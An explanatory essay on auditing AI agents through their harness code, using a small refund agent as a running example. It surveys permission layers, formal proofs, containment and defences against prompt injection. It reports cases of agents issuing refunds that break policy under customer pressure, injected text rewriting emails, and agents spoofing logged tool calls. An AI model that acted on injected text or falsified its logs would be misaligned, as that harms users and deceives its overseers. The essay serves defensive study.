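# Conventional Software Assurance Applied to AI Agent Orchestration Code

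## What an agent is built from and what software assurance can show

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that runs it in a loop and carries out the actions it chooses. The model is a neural network that turns text into text. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. The rest of the agent is an ordinary program, called the harness, scaffold or orchestration code. It includes the loop, the tools, the permissions and the code that handles the text the model receives. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and examines the source code of eleven such systems, mostly coding agents, to see what a harness contains. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) excludes from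 the harness the weights, the training data and the environment that the agent works on, such as a company's code or its customer database.

Software assurance is the set of methods that give engineers grounds to believe that a program does what it should and has no serious weaknesses. The main ones are code review, static analysis, testing and formal verification. A harness is code, so all of them apply to it. Whether applying them amounts to an audit of the agent is disputed, and older guidance gives little help. Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) wrote *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* as a baseline for the US standards institute NIST before agents of this kind were in use. They set machine-learning code aside as a case for specialised testing, and they leave out configuration files and execution permissions, though they call both vital. Several of the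 harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined keep their permission rules in configuration files.

### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the working environment, and the user's message. It sends this to the model, which replies with either an answer to the user or a tool call, a structured request that the harness run a named function with given arguments. If the reply is a tool call, the harness parses it, runs the function, appends the output to the context, and queries the model again. The loop stops when a reply contains no tool call. A single user message can lead to hundreds of passes through the loop.

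The model learns what functions exist from tool definitions. Each one gives a function's name, a schema for its arguments and a description in plain language. Codex, for instance, has a tool named "shell", described as running a shell command and returning the output. Its schema requires one argument, the command. A program can check arguments against the schema, but the description is prose for the model to read, so it behaves more like part of the prompt.

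Most harnesses have a permission layer, which is code that checks a parsed tool call before it runs and either allows it, refuses it or asks a person. This layer is easy to confuse with text about permissions. Codex, for example, also inserts a message into the context that explains which folders the model may write to and when to ask for approval, but the message doesn't enforce those limits. Gertler and colleagues point out that such instructions are context, and that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion.

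The trace is the recorded sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results in one run. It differs from the context, at least in long runs. When a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, so anyone who wants the full trace has to store it separately.

### A refund agent

The program below is a small customer-service agent with three tools, and later sections return to it. Its permission layer caps a refund at 100 dollars and sends it only to the payment method used for the original order.

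```
PROMPT = "Help customers with refunds. Refund damaged goods only."
TOOLS  = [lookup_order, issue_refund, send_email]

function allowed(call):                     # the permission layer
    if call.name != "issue_refund":
        return true
    order = database.get(call.order_id)
    return call.amount <= 100
       and call.payee == order.payment_method

function run(message):                      # the loop
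    context = [PROMPT, definitions(TOOLS), message]
    repeat:
        reply = model(context)
        context.append(reply)
        if reply contains no tool call:
            return reply
        call = parse(reply)
        if allowed(call): result = execute(call)
        else:             result = "refused"
        context.append(result)
```

Every tool call passes through `allowed` before it runs. If the database is right and `execute` does only what its name suggests, this program will not pay out 101 dollars in one call or pay a card other than the one on the order, whatever the model writes and even if a customer has manipulated it.

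The rule about damaged goods, by contrast, appears only in the prompt. The function `allowed` receives an order number, an amount and a payee, none of which shows whether a teapot arrived damaged. A programmer could add an argument called `damaged` to the refund tool, but the model would fill it in, so the check would confirm only that the model had said the goods were damaged. A second model could judge the damage from a photograph. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) calls this an inferential check, which is slower and less predictable than the computational checks that ordinary code performs. If a warehouse worker inspected the returned teapot and entered the result in the database, code could enforce the rule by relying on the worker's finding.

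Real agents encounter the payee rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a retail benchmark in which a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to a PayPal account. The prompt stated the policy explicitly, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund anyway. When a system called Agent-C enforced the same rule in code, the agent refused and transferred the customer to a person. Agents can make the same mistake when the customer isn't hostile. In a transcript reproduced in *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer politely asks for a refund of 989.70 dollars to a Mastercard for a tablet bought with a gift card. The agent had already looked up the order, including the payment method, but still promised the Mastercard refund. A coded gate blocked the refund and returned the reason to the model.

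### What a clean result establishes

In code review, a person reads the program. Black and colleagues suggest manual review for small, risky pieces of code, typically under 100 lines, with pointed questions such as whether the software demands authorisation when it should. The refund agent fails on that question. `allowed` checks only refunds, so the agent will look up any order for anyone who types in a number, and will email the details to any address. Kamath and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a running agent guarded by DynaGuard, a system in which a second model checks the first. The agent disclosed an order to a customer whose identity it had not confirmed. Review is good at finding missing rules, but a clean review means only that one reader, with particular questions in mind, found nothing wrong. That reader may have misread the code or not thought to ask about a flaw.

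Static analysis examines a program without running it, to find defects or show that some are absent. Suppose the model invents an order number. `database.get` then finds no order, and two lines later the program tries to read a payment method from the missing order. An analyser can trace that possibility through the code without anyone having to think of an invented number. The result may be worse than a crash, because in a language that silently returns an empty value at that point, a call with an empty payee would match it and pass the check. All of `allowed` is model-dependent code, meaning harness code whose data or control flow depends on the model's output. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) singles out such code for attention because it must handle a vast range of values.

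A clean report from an analyser shows at most that certain kinds of defect are absent. With many tools, it shows only that the tool found none. Black and colleagues list authentication problems among the things such tools have trouble finding, and the most serious flaw in the example is a missing identity check. An analyser can't detect that the check is missing unless somebody supplies a rule that the shop requires one.

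Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what they should be. The test oracle is whatever decides that a result is correct. The oracle for `allowed` is simple, since 100.00 dollars should pass and 100.01 should not. A tester who tries odd inputs will also discover that minus 500 passes, which some payment services might treat as a charge. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing shows the presence of bugs and never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* traces an exception to the same piece of Dijkstra's writing, which is that if the possible inputs are few, one can try them all. There are only 100,000 whole-cent amounts up to 1,000 dollars, and a computer could run `allowed` on every one. That would show whether the cap works for those amounts and the orders in the test, but it would not test the free text that customers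 type.

Almost no program can be tested exhaustively, so engineers measure how thorough a partial test is. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute. Black and colleagues recommend at least 80%, but warn that even very high coverage "guarantees little". Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool introduces small errors into the program, such as changing `<=` to `<` in the cap, and counts how many the tests catch. Here, only a refund of exactly 100 dollars would expose the change. Testing can also check the damaged-goods rule to a limited extent. A tester invents customers, decides which of them have broken teapots, and counts how often the whole agent pays the others. The resulting rate applies only to those invented customers and that version of the model, and does not rule out a mistake on the next customer.

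Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets a stated specification for every input. It is the strongest assurance that conventional methods offer an auditor of agents. For the refund agent, one could try to prove that `issue_refund` never executes with an amount above 100 dollars. The inputs include every possible reply from the model, so the proof would need no assumptions about the model's weights.

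A formal proof also guarantees less than it may seem to. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof that its binary code implements its specification and protects data from unauthorised reading and change. The proof does not cover leaks through timing, and it assumes that the hardware works and that some hand-reviewed low-level code is correct. The seL4 project warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". For example, two refunds of 90 dollars on the same order satisfy the specification of the refund cap, but the shop owner probably would not want to allow both.

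The rule that Kamath and colleagues wrote for their retail agent has a similar gap. The policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The coded condition accepts the original payment method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", without checking whose card it is. Unless the refund tool checks ownership itself, a refund could go to someone else's gift card and still satisfy the rule.

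Until recently, people usually avoided proofs because they were expensive, but that reason is weakening. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a coding agent that proved every lemma it was given from an expert-grade library for Coq, a proof assistant, with up to thirty attempts at each and no human help. Stating the right thing to prove has not become similarly easy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, identifies specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the meaning. Kamath and colleagues report that frontier models can write rules in Agent-C's own small language, so the difficulty may depend a good deal on the target language.

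### Able to, tends to, did

Much confusion about auditing agents comes from not distinguishing what an agent can do, what it tends to do, and what it did in a given run. In the retail experiment, the evidence of what the agent did is a trace in which Sonnet 4.5 tried to send money to a difficult customer's PayPal account. Across the benchmark tasks, with no guard in place, Sonnet 4.5 conformed to the policies 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. These rates measure the tendencies of two 2025 models with particular prompts, and a newer model would need a fresh measurement. With the coded checks, both models scored 100%, which reflects what the agent could do, because the harness withheld any call that broke a coded rule.

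When applied to a harness, review, static analysis and proof mostly show what an agent is able to do. They can show that the refund agent never exceeds its cap in a single call, but they cannot rule out that it will refund an intact teapot to everyone who complains convincingly, because its permissions allow those refunds. Testing for that requires running the model many times. A trace records one run and is only as reliable as whatever records it. Gertler and colleagues cite an investigation in which agents had spoofed tool calls, so the logged commands differed from the ones that ran.

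### Three views

On the code-first view, much of an agent's behaviour can be audited through its harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the trend behind this view, in which developers move memory, procedures and rules of interaction out of the weights and into files and programs that a person can inspect. On the model-first view, behaviour comes from the model, so auditing the harness reveals little about it. One argument for this view is that the coding-benchmark results reported for a harness of about 100 lines are in the same range as those for vastly larger ones, according to Barbaste and colleagues. On the containment view, developers treat the model as an untrusted part and assure the system around it instead of trying to verify the model. seL4 serves a similar purpose in conventional computing by letting critical software run beside untrusted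 programs.

These views differ on how much of an agent's behavior code determines, and on whether the rules that code can enforce, like the cap, matter more than those it can't, like the one about the teapot's condition. They also differ on whether limiting each action is enough to make the overall result safe. Dantas and colleagues found runtime guarantees that cover single steps or short stretches of a task, but none that cover a whole task. Another disagreement is over how long an audit stays valid. Coding agents now write parts of their own harness, and a review of `allowed` covers only the version the reviewer read.

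## The case for auditing an agent through its code

A language model produces only text, so the refund agent pays a customer through its harness, which parses the model's reply, checks it and calls the payment service. The code-first view starts from this fact. If every effect an agent has on the world passes through code, someone who understands the code knows every kind of effect the agent can have. These effects include the refund agent's messages, which reach the customer through the line `return reply`. But this line passes on whatever the model wrote, so reading it doesn't help anyone predict whether a message will be true.

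Code also makes it easier to hold people accountable, because a reviewer can read it, compare today's version with last month's, and find out who made each change. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a programmer at Facebook adds a line that cuts the popularity of users from an ethnic minority by 10%. A court could find the line, its author and the managers behind it, and could clear everyone else. If the same bias arose inside a neural network, there would be no such line. Similarly, raising the refund agent's cap from 100 to 1,000 dollars changes one number, and version-control software records who changed it. A new model might also grant refunds more readily, but nobody could identify the part of it responsible.

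### A proof over every possible output

The view's most powerful argument concerns proof. Let H be the harness, m the sequence of everything the model outputs during a run, and P a property such as "no single refund exceeds 100 dollars". The auditor tries to prove this:

```
for every output sequence m, the run of H on m satisfies P
```

The proof for the refund agent is by induction on the number of turns. Before the first turn the agent has paid nothing, so P holds. Suppose P holds after some number of turns, and the model then produces another reply, which may be anything. If the reply contains no tool call, the loop ends without a payment. If it contains a refund that `allowed` rejects, the harness appends the word "refused" and pays nothing. If `allowed` accepts the refund, the amount is at most 100 dollars, because the function returns true for a refund only in that case. The other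 two tools pay nothing, provided they have no hidden side effects. P therefore holds after the new turn, and so after any number of turns.

This reasoning doesn't depend on how the model chooses its replies. A different model may make different sequences of replies likely, but the proof covers all of them, so it still holds. The auditor doesn't need to understand the model's weights. The proof holds even under prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that someone has planted in the text it reads.

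Proving something about the model itself is much harder. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a tool that explores a model's possible responses to a prompt and computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the response has some property. This improves on sampling, which seldom finds rare responses. However, the bounds apply only to one model and one prompt, so an auditor would have to recompute them for a new model or a differently worded complaint.

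Several recent papers apply the all-outputs argument to agents. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses the same kind of induction, with an automatic solver that checks each proposed action against the current state and a fixed set of safety rules. Its theorem assumes that every action passes through the checking component and that the model cannot read or alter that component. *Containment Verification* (2026) presents a proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The proof holds for any action the model chooses, as long as the action has the right data type. The paper's list of what a user must still trust includes the policy, the Dafny tools and a small piece of connecting code, but not the model, its prompts or its training.

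One assumption on the list is that every real effect passes through the interface the proof describes. The code-first view starts from this premise, and someone has to check it for each deployment. If the shop later gives its agent a web browser logged in to the payment service, the proof about `issue_refund` remains valid, but the agent can send money through the browser without calling that function.

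### Principles from 1975

Security engineers had worked out much of this by 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers. One principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Another, economy of mechanism, requires the protective part to be as small and simple as possible. They reasoned that normal use won't expose a mistake that permits improper access, because ordinary users don't attempt it. Somebody has to find the mistake by reading the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much of it.

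Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user has only the authority that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued this mainly for limiting the damage from accidents, but they also noted that auditors have fewer programs to examine when someone asks whether a privilege has been misused.

The refund agent does well on complete mediation, because every tool call goes through `allowed`, and on economy, because that function is six lines long. It does badly on least privilege, because it can email any customer's order to anyone. It also breaks the principle of fail-safe defaults, that a system should refuse anything not explicitly permitted. `allowed` returns true for every tool except refunds, so if a programmer adds a tool that deletes accounts, the model can use it immediately.

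The reference monitor, an idea from the same decade, is a small, protected component that checks every access before it happens. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports that recent agent frameworks adapt it to intercept tool calls. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which presents a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, also traces agent defences to the 1975 principles. Saltzer and Schroeder offered those principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They cautioned that a narrow focus on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat could create false confidence in the whole system.

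### Agents built from steps that people can follow

A reference monitor limits what an agent does. Some AI-safety researchers also hope for an agent whose structure lets people see what it is trying to do. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, proposed an early version of this idea in *The spectrum* (2022). They contrast supervising outcomes, where developers adjust a system towards whatever scores well, with supervising process, where developers build it from steps that each make sense on their own. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold. Similarly, a system for reviewing medical studies could assess whether each study addresses the question, whether it is a randomised trial and how high its risk of bias is, and a person could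 check each answer. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this approach "safety by construction", because a system that nobody optimises for a final score has no incentive to game it.

Paul Christiano made a related argument about language-model agents in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wrote that such agents consist of model calls that solve tasks people can understand, joined by interfaces people can understand. He thought that, at a fixed level of capability, an agent with a better harness and a smaller model is safer than one with a larger model, because it is easier to oversee and its model is less likely to have learned to deceive its trainers.

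*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) describes agents that store their goals, beliefs and plans as English sentences in files. The surrounding program determines how those sentences lead to action. An overseer can open the file and read the goal, but must also understand the code, because the program could in principle treat every stored task as an instruction to do the opposite. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have accepted this in discussion, and claim only that someone who knows the architecture can interpret the text fairly easily.

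Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate the size of the benefit, starting from figures by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. His figures imply about a 10% chance that humanity catastrophically loses control of human-level AI if someone builds it. One set of adjustments for language agents lowers this to 0.05%, and a more modest set lowers it to 1.9%. They chose the adjustments to illustrate their own judgement, so the results are not independent evidence for it.

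One objection is that the underlying model might have goals of its own and write misleading plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that the model is not told that its outputs drive an agent and has no information about the agent's architecture. That is a poor description of current agents. Codex, for example, gives its model a list of tools and explains its permissions. Their other reply, that any long-term scheme would have to be stored in readable memory, is stronger, though it depends on someone recognising the scheme. A reader of their online version asked why they didn't discuss attacks on the base model, which had worried Christiano in earlier work. Another critic, Yum, argued in 2024 that making such agents easier to align would also make them more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini answered that the original claim concerned only loss of control.

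Conjecture, the AI company where Leahy and Alfour work, wants to move more of the thinking itself into inspectable programs. Its proposal *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how. Developers would use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it remains, much as Rust programmers mark code that lacks the usual memory protections. Leahy and Alfour describe how people could review a program before it runs, while it runs, and afterwards from its trace. They admit that model-written programs can become a mess without strict engineering, and they call some of their later plans highly speculative. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* objects that if the company has to restrict access to its system for safety, outsiders must trust its claims about the system's safety properties, as they do with black-box models today.

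All these proposals depend on agents continuing to work in separate, understandable steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun considered this an open question. They wrote that a system built from such steps might reject changes that blur the roles of its parts, but that developers can almost always improve a chosen score by training all the parts together, which "messes with the meaning of the components". A commenter, habryka, raised a similar objection with Christiano. He predicted more training on whole tasks in complicated environments and said the results would not be "particularly easy to audit or align". Christiano replied that such training would probably add little, and offered to bet that gains from written reasoning and tool use would grow.

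Christiano was right about tools and written reasoning, but habryka seems to have been right about training, since developers now routinely use reinforcement learning on long tasks. It is less clear how this affects legibility. In the same discussion, habryka later pointed to strange passages in the written reasoning of DeepSeek's models, and another commenter replied that models are still bad at long chains of reasoning they don't write down. Process supervision also survives as a training method, in which the developer rewards each action by an overseer's judgement of it rather than by its consequences. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that since 2025 this has also been called MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

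### Design patterns for untrusted text

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker can take over the model, and they look for agent designs that limit the harm. This requires much less than understanding the model's reasoning. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current class of language models can offer reliable guarantees, so all six of their patterns restrict what the agent can do.

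The simplest pattern is the action selector. The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results, so the results can't influence it. In "plan-then-execute", the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Asked to send today's schedule to John Doe, it plans to read the calendar and then email John. Malicious text in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email. "Code-then-execute" replaces the list with a program that the model writes in advance, but malicious text can still rewrite the email body.

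Two other patterns separate the model that reads from the model that acts. In "map-reduce", an isolated model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no to whether a file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause a wrong answer, but can do little else. The dual-model pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to Simon Willison, has a privileged model that plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary code passes the quarantined model's answers as variables that the privileged model can use but whose contents it can't read. The sixth pattern, context minimisation, deletes the user's original message before the model writes its answer, so that a customer who asks for a car quote can't also use the message to get the model to offer a discount.

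Later work has formalized some of this in definitions that proofs can use. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) models the dual-model pattern by letting the attacker choose every answer the quarantined model gives. It compares the resulting agent with a reference agent that follows its plan and gets those answers from a fixed function, with both under the same monitor. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a monitor that removes certain tools from an agent as soon as it reads untrusted content, which is close to the guiding principle written as code.

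A strict reading of the principle would forbid the shop's refund agent from paying refunds at all, because its first input is a message from a customer, who may be lying. The customer-service bot that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use as an example only fetches a link to an order or refers people to a settings page.

### What a property can express

The first objection to the code-first view is that P must be something code can express using information the harness has. The refund cap meets this condition, but the rule about damaged goods meets it only if someone trustworthy records the damage. A proof covers the effects the harness permits, but not why the model requested them.

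Experiments have run into this limit. When Yu and colleagues attacked a banking agent behind their coded rules, no money reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent diverted a payment to someone in the account's history, which the policy allowed. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through an existing tool for checking rules about sequences of events, and found that the value of such checks depended as much on what the trace recorded as on what the rule language could express. Speed is less of an obstacle, since Dantas and colleagues cite monitors that need only milliseconds per rule. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) explains the limit more generally, saying that an argument can ignore how reliable a model is only where something else can formally validate the model's contribution. This may be impossible for many questions,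 such as whether an external parser is safe.

Defenders can answer that an auditor doesn't need to know the model's intentions if the worst effect the code permits is tolerable. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) takes roughly this position. It treats the model as an adversary that may do anything, and regards guarantees about its usual behaviour as extra reassurance. It would reserve proof for the few skills (stored packages of instructions and code) that can take high-impact actions such as making payments or starting new processes.

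This answer works well for a narrow agent. If the shop limits total refunds per day, it can state the most it could lose to refunds in a day, whatever the model outputs. The answer works much less well for a coding agent that can run any shell command, because such an agent is able to delete the user's files.

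## The case that behaviour comes from the model, not the code

A coding agent with shell access can delete its user's files at any time, but it usually doesn't. If nothing in its harness prevents the deletion, the reason must lie mainly in the model. Proponents of the model-first view generalise from cases like this. Code may determine which actions are available to an agent, but people who worry about an agent usually want to know which of those actions it will take.

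A harness resembles an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs. The Python interpreter's source code shows how Python adds numbers and opens files, but finding out whether a particular script sends invoices or wipes a disk requires reading that script. Similarly, the refund agent's loop shows that the program parses, checks and runs each tool call, but not which call the model will make when a customer complains about a teapot.

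An agent is harder to audit than a script because an auditor can read the script before it runs. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an example in JAZ, a framework that adds a function called `invoke` to Python. A language model writes the body of `invoke` afresh at every call, whereas programmers write the body of an ordinary function in advance. The usual agent loop is a special case in which the model writes code for one step and ends by calling `invoke` again with the history so far. Li and colleagues remark that `invoke` "does not have a static implementation", so a static analyser that reaches the call has no body to examine.

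JAZ scored 73% on the memory-heavy part of StuLife, a benchmark that simulates a student's year in 1,284 tasks. Letta, a harness with a purpose-built memory system, scored between 62% and 67% at several times the cost. A reader can inspect Letta's procedure for storing and recalling information, but JAZ only suggests a template for handing work on when the context fills up, and the model writes the code that does it.

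### Possible traces and likely traces

The comparison can be made exact. Before each turn the harness builds a context c, the model gives a reply y, and a result r comes back. The probability of a whole trace is then a product:

```
P(trace) = M(y1 | c1) × W(r1 | y1) × M(y2 | c2) × W(r2 | y1, r1, y2) × ...
```

M is the model's probability of giving that reply to that context. W is the probability that the tools and the outside world return that result, given what has happened so far. The harness controls which calls run, so it determines which traces can occur. If `allowed` rejects a refund of 101 dollars, every trace in which that payment goes through has probability zero. The model's choices determine which of the remaining traces are common and which are rare, given what customers write and what the database contains.

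An audit of the harness can establish that the refund cap holds, because it holds on every possible trace. The rule about damaged goods holds on only some traces, and the code does not constrain the probability that a run obeys it.

The harness has some influence on the probabilities because it writes the contexts. Deleting the sentence about damaged goods from the refund agent's prompt would leave its permissions unchanged, but most models would probably pay more people. Someone reading the code can guess the direction of such an effect but not its size, and sometimes even the direction depends on the model. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), two people who work on Anthropic's coding agent describe cutting its system prompt by 80% for their newest models and keeping the full prompt for older ones. Examples in the prompt had helped early models,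 but newer ones did better without them.

### Two models in the same program

Suppose the shop tries two models in the refund agent. A thousand customers each ask for 80 dollars back, and 300 of them have goods in perfect condition. With the first model, the agent asks what broke and how, rejects vague stories, and pays only 15 of the 300. With the second, it accepts almost any story and pays 290. The shop loses 1,200 dollars to undeserved refunds with the first model and 23,200 with the second.

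Both models stay under the cap and pay only the original cards. Code review and the analyser would produce the same findings for both, and the proof from the previous section would still hold. The shop's files might differ only in the model name in a configuration file. If the supplier updates the model without changing its name, the files would be identical.

These numbers are invented, but Anthropic has published real comparisons of this kind. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Lance Martin describes an agent that summarises its own context when it runs out of space. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much room it had for this. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers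 added code that cleared the context. With Opus 4.5 in the same harness, the habit was gone and the extra code was useless. This is weaker evidence than the BrowseComp scores because Anthropic gives no rates for the habit, but it is closer to what an auditor cares about.

### What a shell does to the set

The refund agent has only three tools, so its possible traces are few enough to describe. If the agent had a general shell tool, those traces would include almost anything the user's account can do, such as downloading another program and running it. A proof that the agent never exceeds the account's permissions would still be valid, but it would rule out few of the actions people worry about.

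A shell also makes a permission layer harder to write. Martin points out that it gives the harness "only a command string", with the same shape for every action. The function `allowed` can compare an amount with 100 because the refund tool has a separate argument for the amount. For a shell command, Claude Code's auto mode uses a second Claude model to judge whether the string is safe. The permission layer is then also probabilistic, so an auditor can't determine from its code which commands it lets through.

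The central part of the coding agent *mini-swe-agent* is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is a shell. Its developers, who also built the SWE-bench coding benchmark, say that a user who wants it to open a pull request (a proposal to change shared code) can "just tell the LM to figure it out". An auditor could therefore understand every line and find no mention of pull requests. The developers say they want to focus attention on the language model rather than the harness around it. SWE-bench also runs a leaderboard that places different models in this same agent, so that differences in score reflect the models.

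### Who holds the view

Most support for the view comes from people who build agents, and they are usually arguing about where to spend engineering effort, not about auditing. Several cite *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) that reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, building in human knowledge helped for a while, but general methods that used much more computation eventually worked better. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that developers should stop trying to build them in by hand.

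The lesson implies that a stronger model will make an agent's handwritten planner or memory system redundant. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, gave an example in a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Engineers used to build elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to produce something like reasoning. Then OpenAI trained models that reasoned without such help, and the extra code often made results worse. Brown expected harnesses to "eventually be washed away by scale". The abstract of Brown's later talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, is less sweeping and lists scaffolds among the things that raise performance when developers use more computation on a task.

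Boris Cherny, the lead engineer of Claude Code, said in Latent Space's *Claude Code* (2025) that "everything is the model" and that a better model "subsumes everything else". He was answering a question about memory systems, so this was not a considered statement about audits, but he does seem to apply the view widely. ayushjj, who took notes on another interview, reports in *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model* that the Claude Code team has a framed copy of Sutton's essay on the wall. Cherny described a standing choice between engineering work that might extend a model's abilities by 10% to 20% and waiting for the next model.

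Gregor Zunic, co-founder of the browser-agent company Browser Use, calls an agent "just a for-loop of messages" in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks* (2026) and says 99% of the work happens inside the model. A sequel, *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, describes a harness of about 600 lines that gives the model raw control of the browser and lets it edit its own helper functions. During one task, the agent needed to upload a file and found no function for it, so it wrote one. The developers learned of this later from the record of code changes.

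If these builders are right, the agents that Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped for, made of steps people can follow, will be outperformed, however useful they are to auditors. But the forecast applies better to some parts of a harness than to others. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (leehanchung, 2026) describes planning loops, retry policies and lists of permitted tools, and predicts that almost all of it will "dissolve into the next generation of models". A better model can replace a planning loop, which makes up for something the model does badly, but the shop may still want a list of permitted tools to limit even an excellent model's authority.

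### Evidence about the model

People who hold the model-first view would use other methods to examine the model. One is behavioural evaluation, in which testers run the agent on many prepared tasks and count what it does. The Claude Code team does this with its full test suite before adopting a new model. A developer can also cite how the model was trained. Cat Wu of that team told Willison that Anthropic trains Claude to be honest and to follow a user's intent even when the user expresses it vaguely. A third method is interpretability research, which looks for meaningful structure in a network's internal activity. Cherny wondered on the Latent Space podcast whether it would one day let people audit what a model has stored.

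Developers already rely on some of this evidence for security. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Cherny calls Opus 5 Anthropic's "least prompt injectable model yet", citing evaluations and deliberate attacks by testers. Reading Claude Code's source could not support that claim. But the evidence has limits. Wu said the team did not have complete confidence in its tests of prompt changes. The podcast host, Swyx, doubted that interpretability could yet pick out individual items of knowledge, and preferred tools with limited knowledge because it is easier to know how to control them.

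### The reply from the code-first side

In *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026) say the opposite, that the harness, not the model, determines what an agent can perceive and how it acts. The claim about perception is sound, since the model receives only what the harness sends it. The claim about action depends on their unusual definition of a harness, which includes the choice of model, so replacing the careful model with the credulous one counts as a change to the harness. Performance measurements don't settle whether the model or the harness matters more either. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found that success rates with the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points across three harnesses, while Hans Gundlach, Zachary Brown and colleagues found that harnesses explained more of the variation in price-performance than models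 did.

A better reply is that many failures are plain defects in code. If `execute` repeats a payment whenever the network times out, the shop may pay some customers twice, and this will happen as often per refund with the careful model as with the credulous one. Anthropic reports ordinary faults of this sort in its hosted agents. A harness bug, a lost network packet and a crashed container all looked the same from outside, and engineers had to open the container to tell them apart. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* argues that such problems matter more as models improve, because the bottleneck shifts to the harness's ability to turn the model's intent into the right action.

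Even Zunic's for-loop needed repair. Browser Use's agents kept finishing too early because the loop stopped whenever a reply contained no tool call. The refund agent has the same rule. Zunic's team added a tool named `done` and made the loop continue until the model called it. Sonnet 4.5 also stopped too early in Anthropic's agent, but there a new model removed the problem. The symptoms were similar, but a code reviewer might have predicted only the one at Browser Use. Some bugs occur only with a particular model in a particular harness, which makes it even harder to decide whether the model or the code is at fault. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani (2026) recommends engineering a solution to every mistake so that the agent doesn't repeat it, whatever the original cause.

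The set of possible traces also limits how much the choice of model can matter. If the shop caps total daily refunds, replacing the careful model with the credulous one can't cost it more than that cap in a day.

Anthropic's engineers used similar reasoning about passwords and access tokens. They had been running code written by Claude in the same container as these credentials, so an attacker's planted text only had to persuade Claude to look for them. Narrowing the tokens' permissions would have helped, but Anthropic thought this relied on guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with them. The engineers moved the tokens to where the generated code could not reach them. Martin likewise recommends dedicated tools for actions that are risky or hard to undo, with separate arguments that a harness can check and log.

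However, narrow tools can limit an agent's performance. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter the results of its own searches, its BrowseComp score rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Anthropic describes this as moving a decision from the harness to the model. Developers of research and coding agents therefore have a strong reason to widen the set of possible traces, and each time they do, an auditor learns less from a bound on that set. A shop that only needs its agent to pay refunds would gain much less from giving it a shell.

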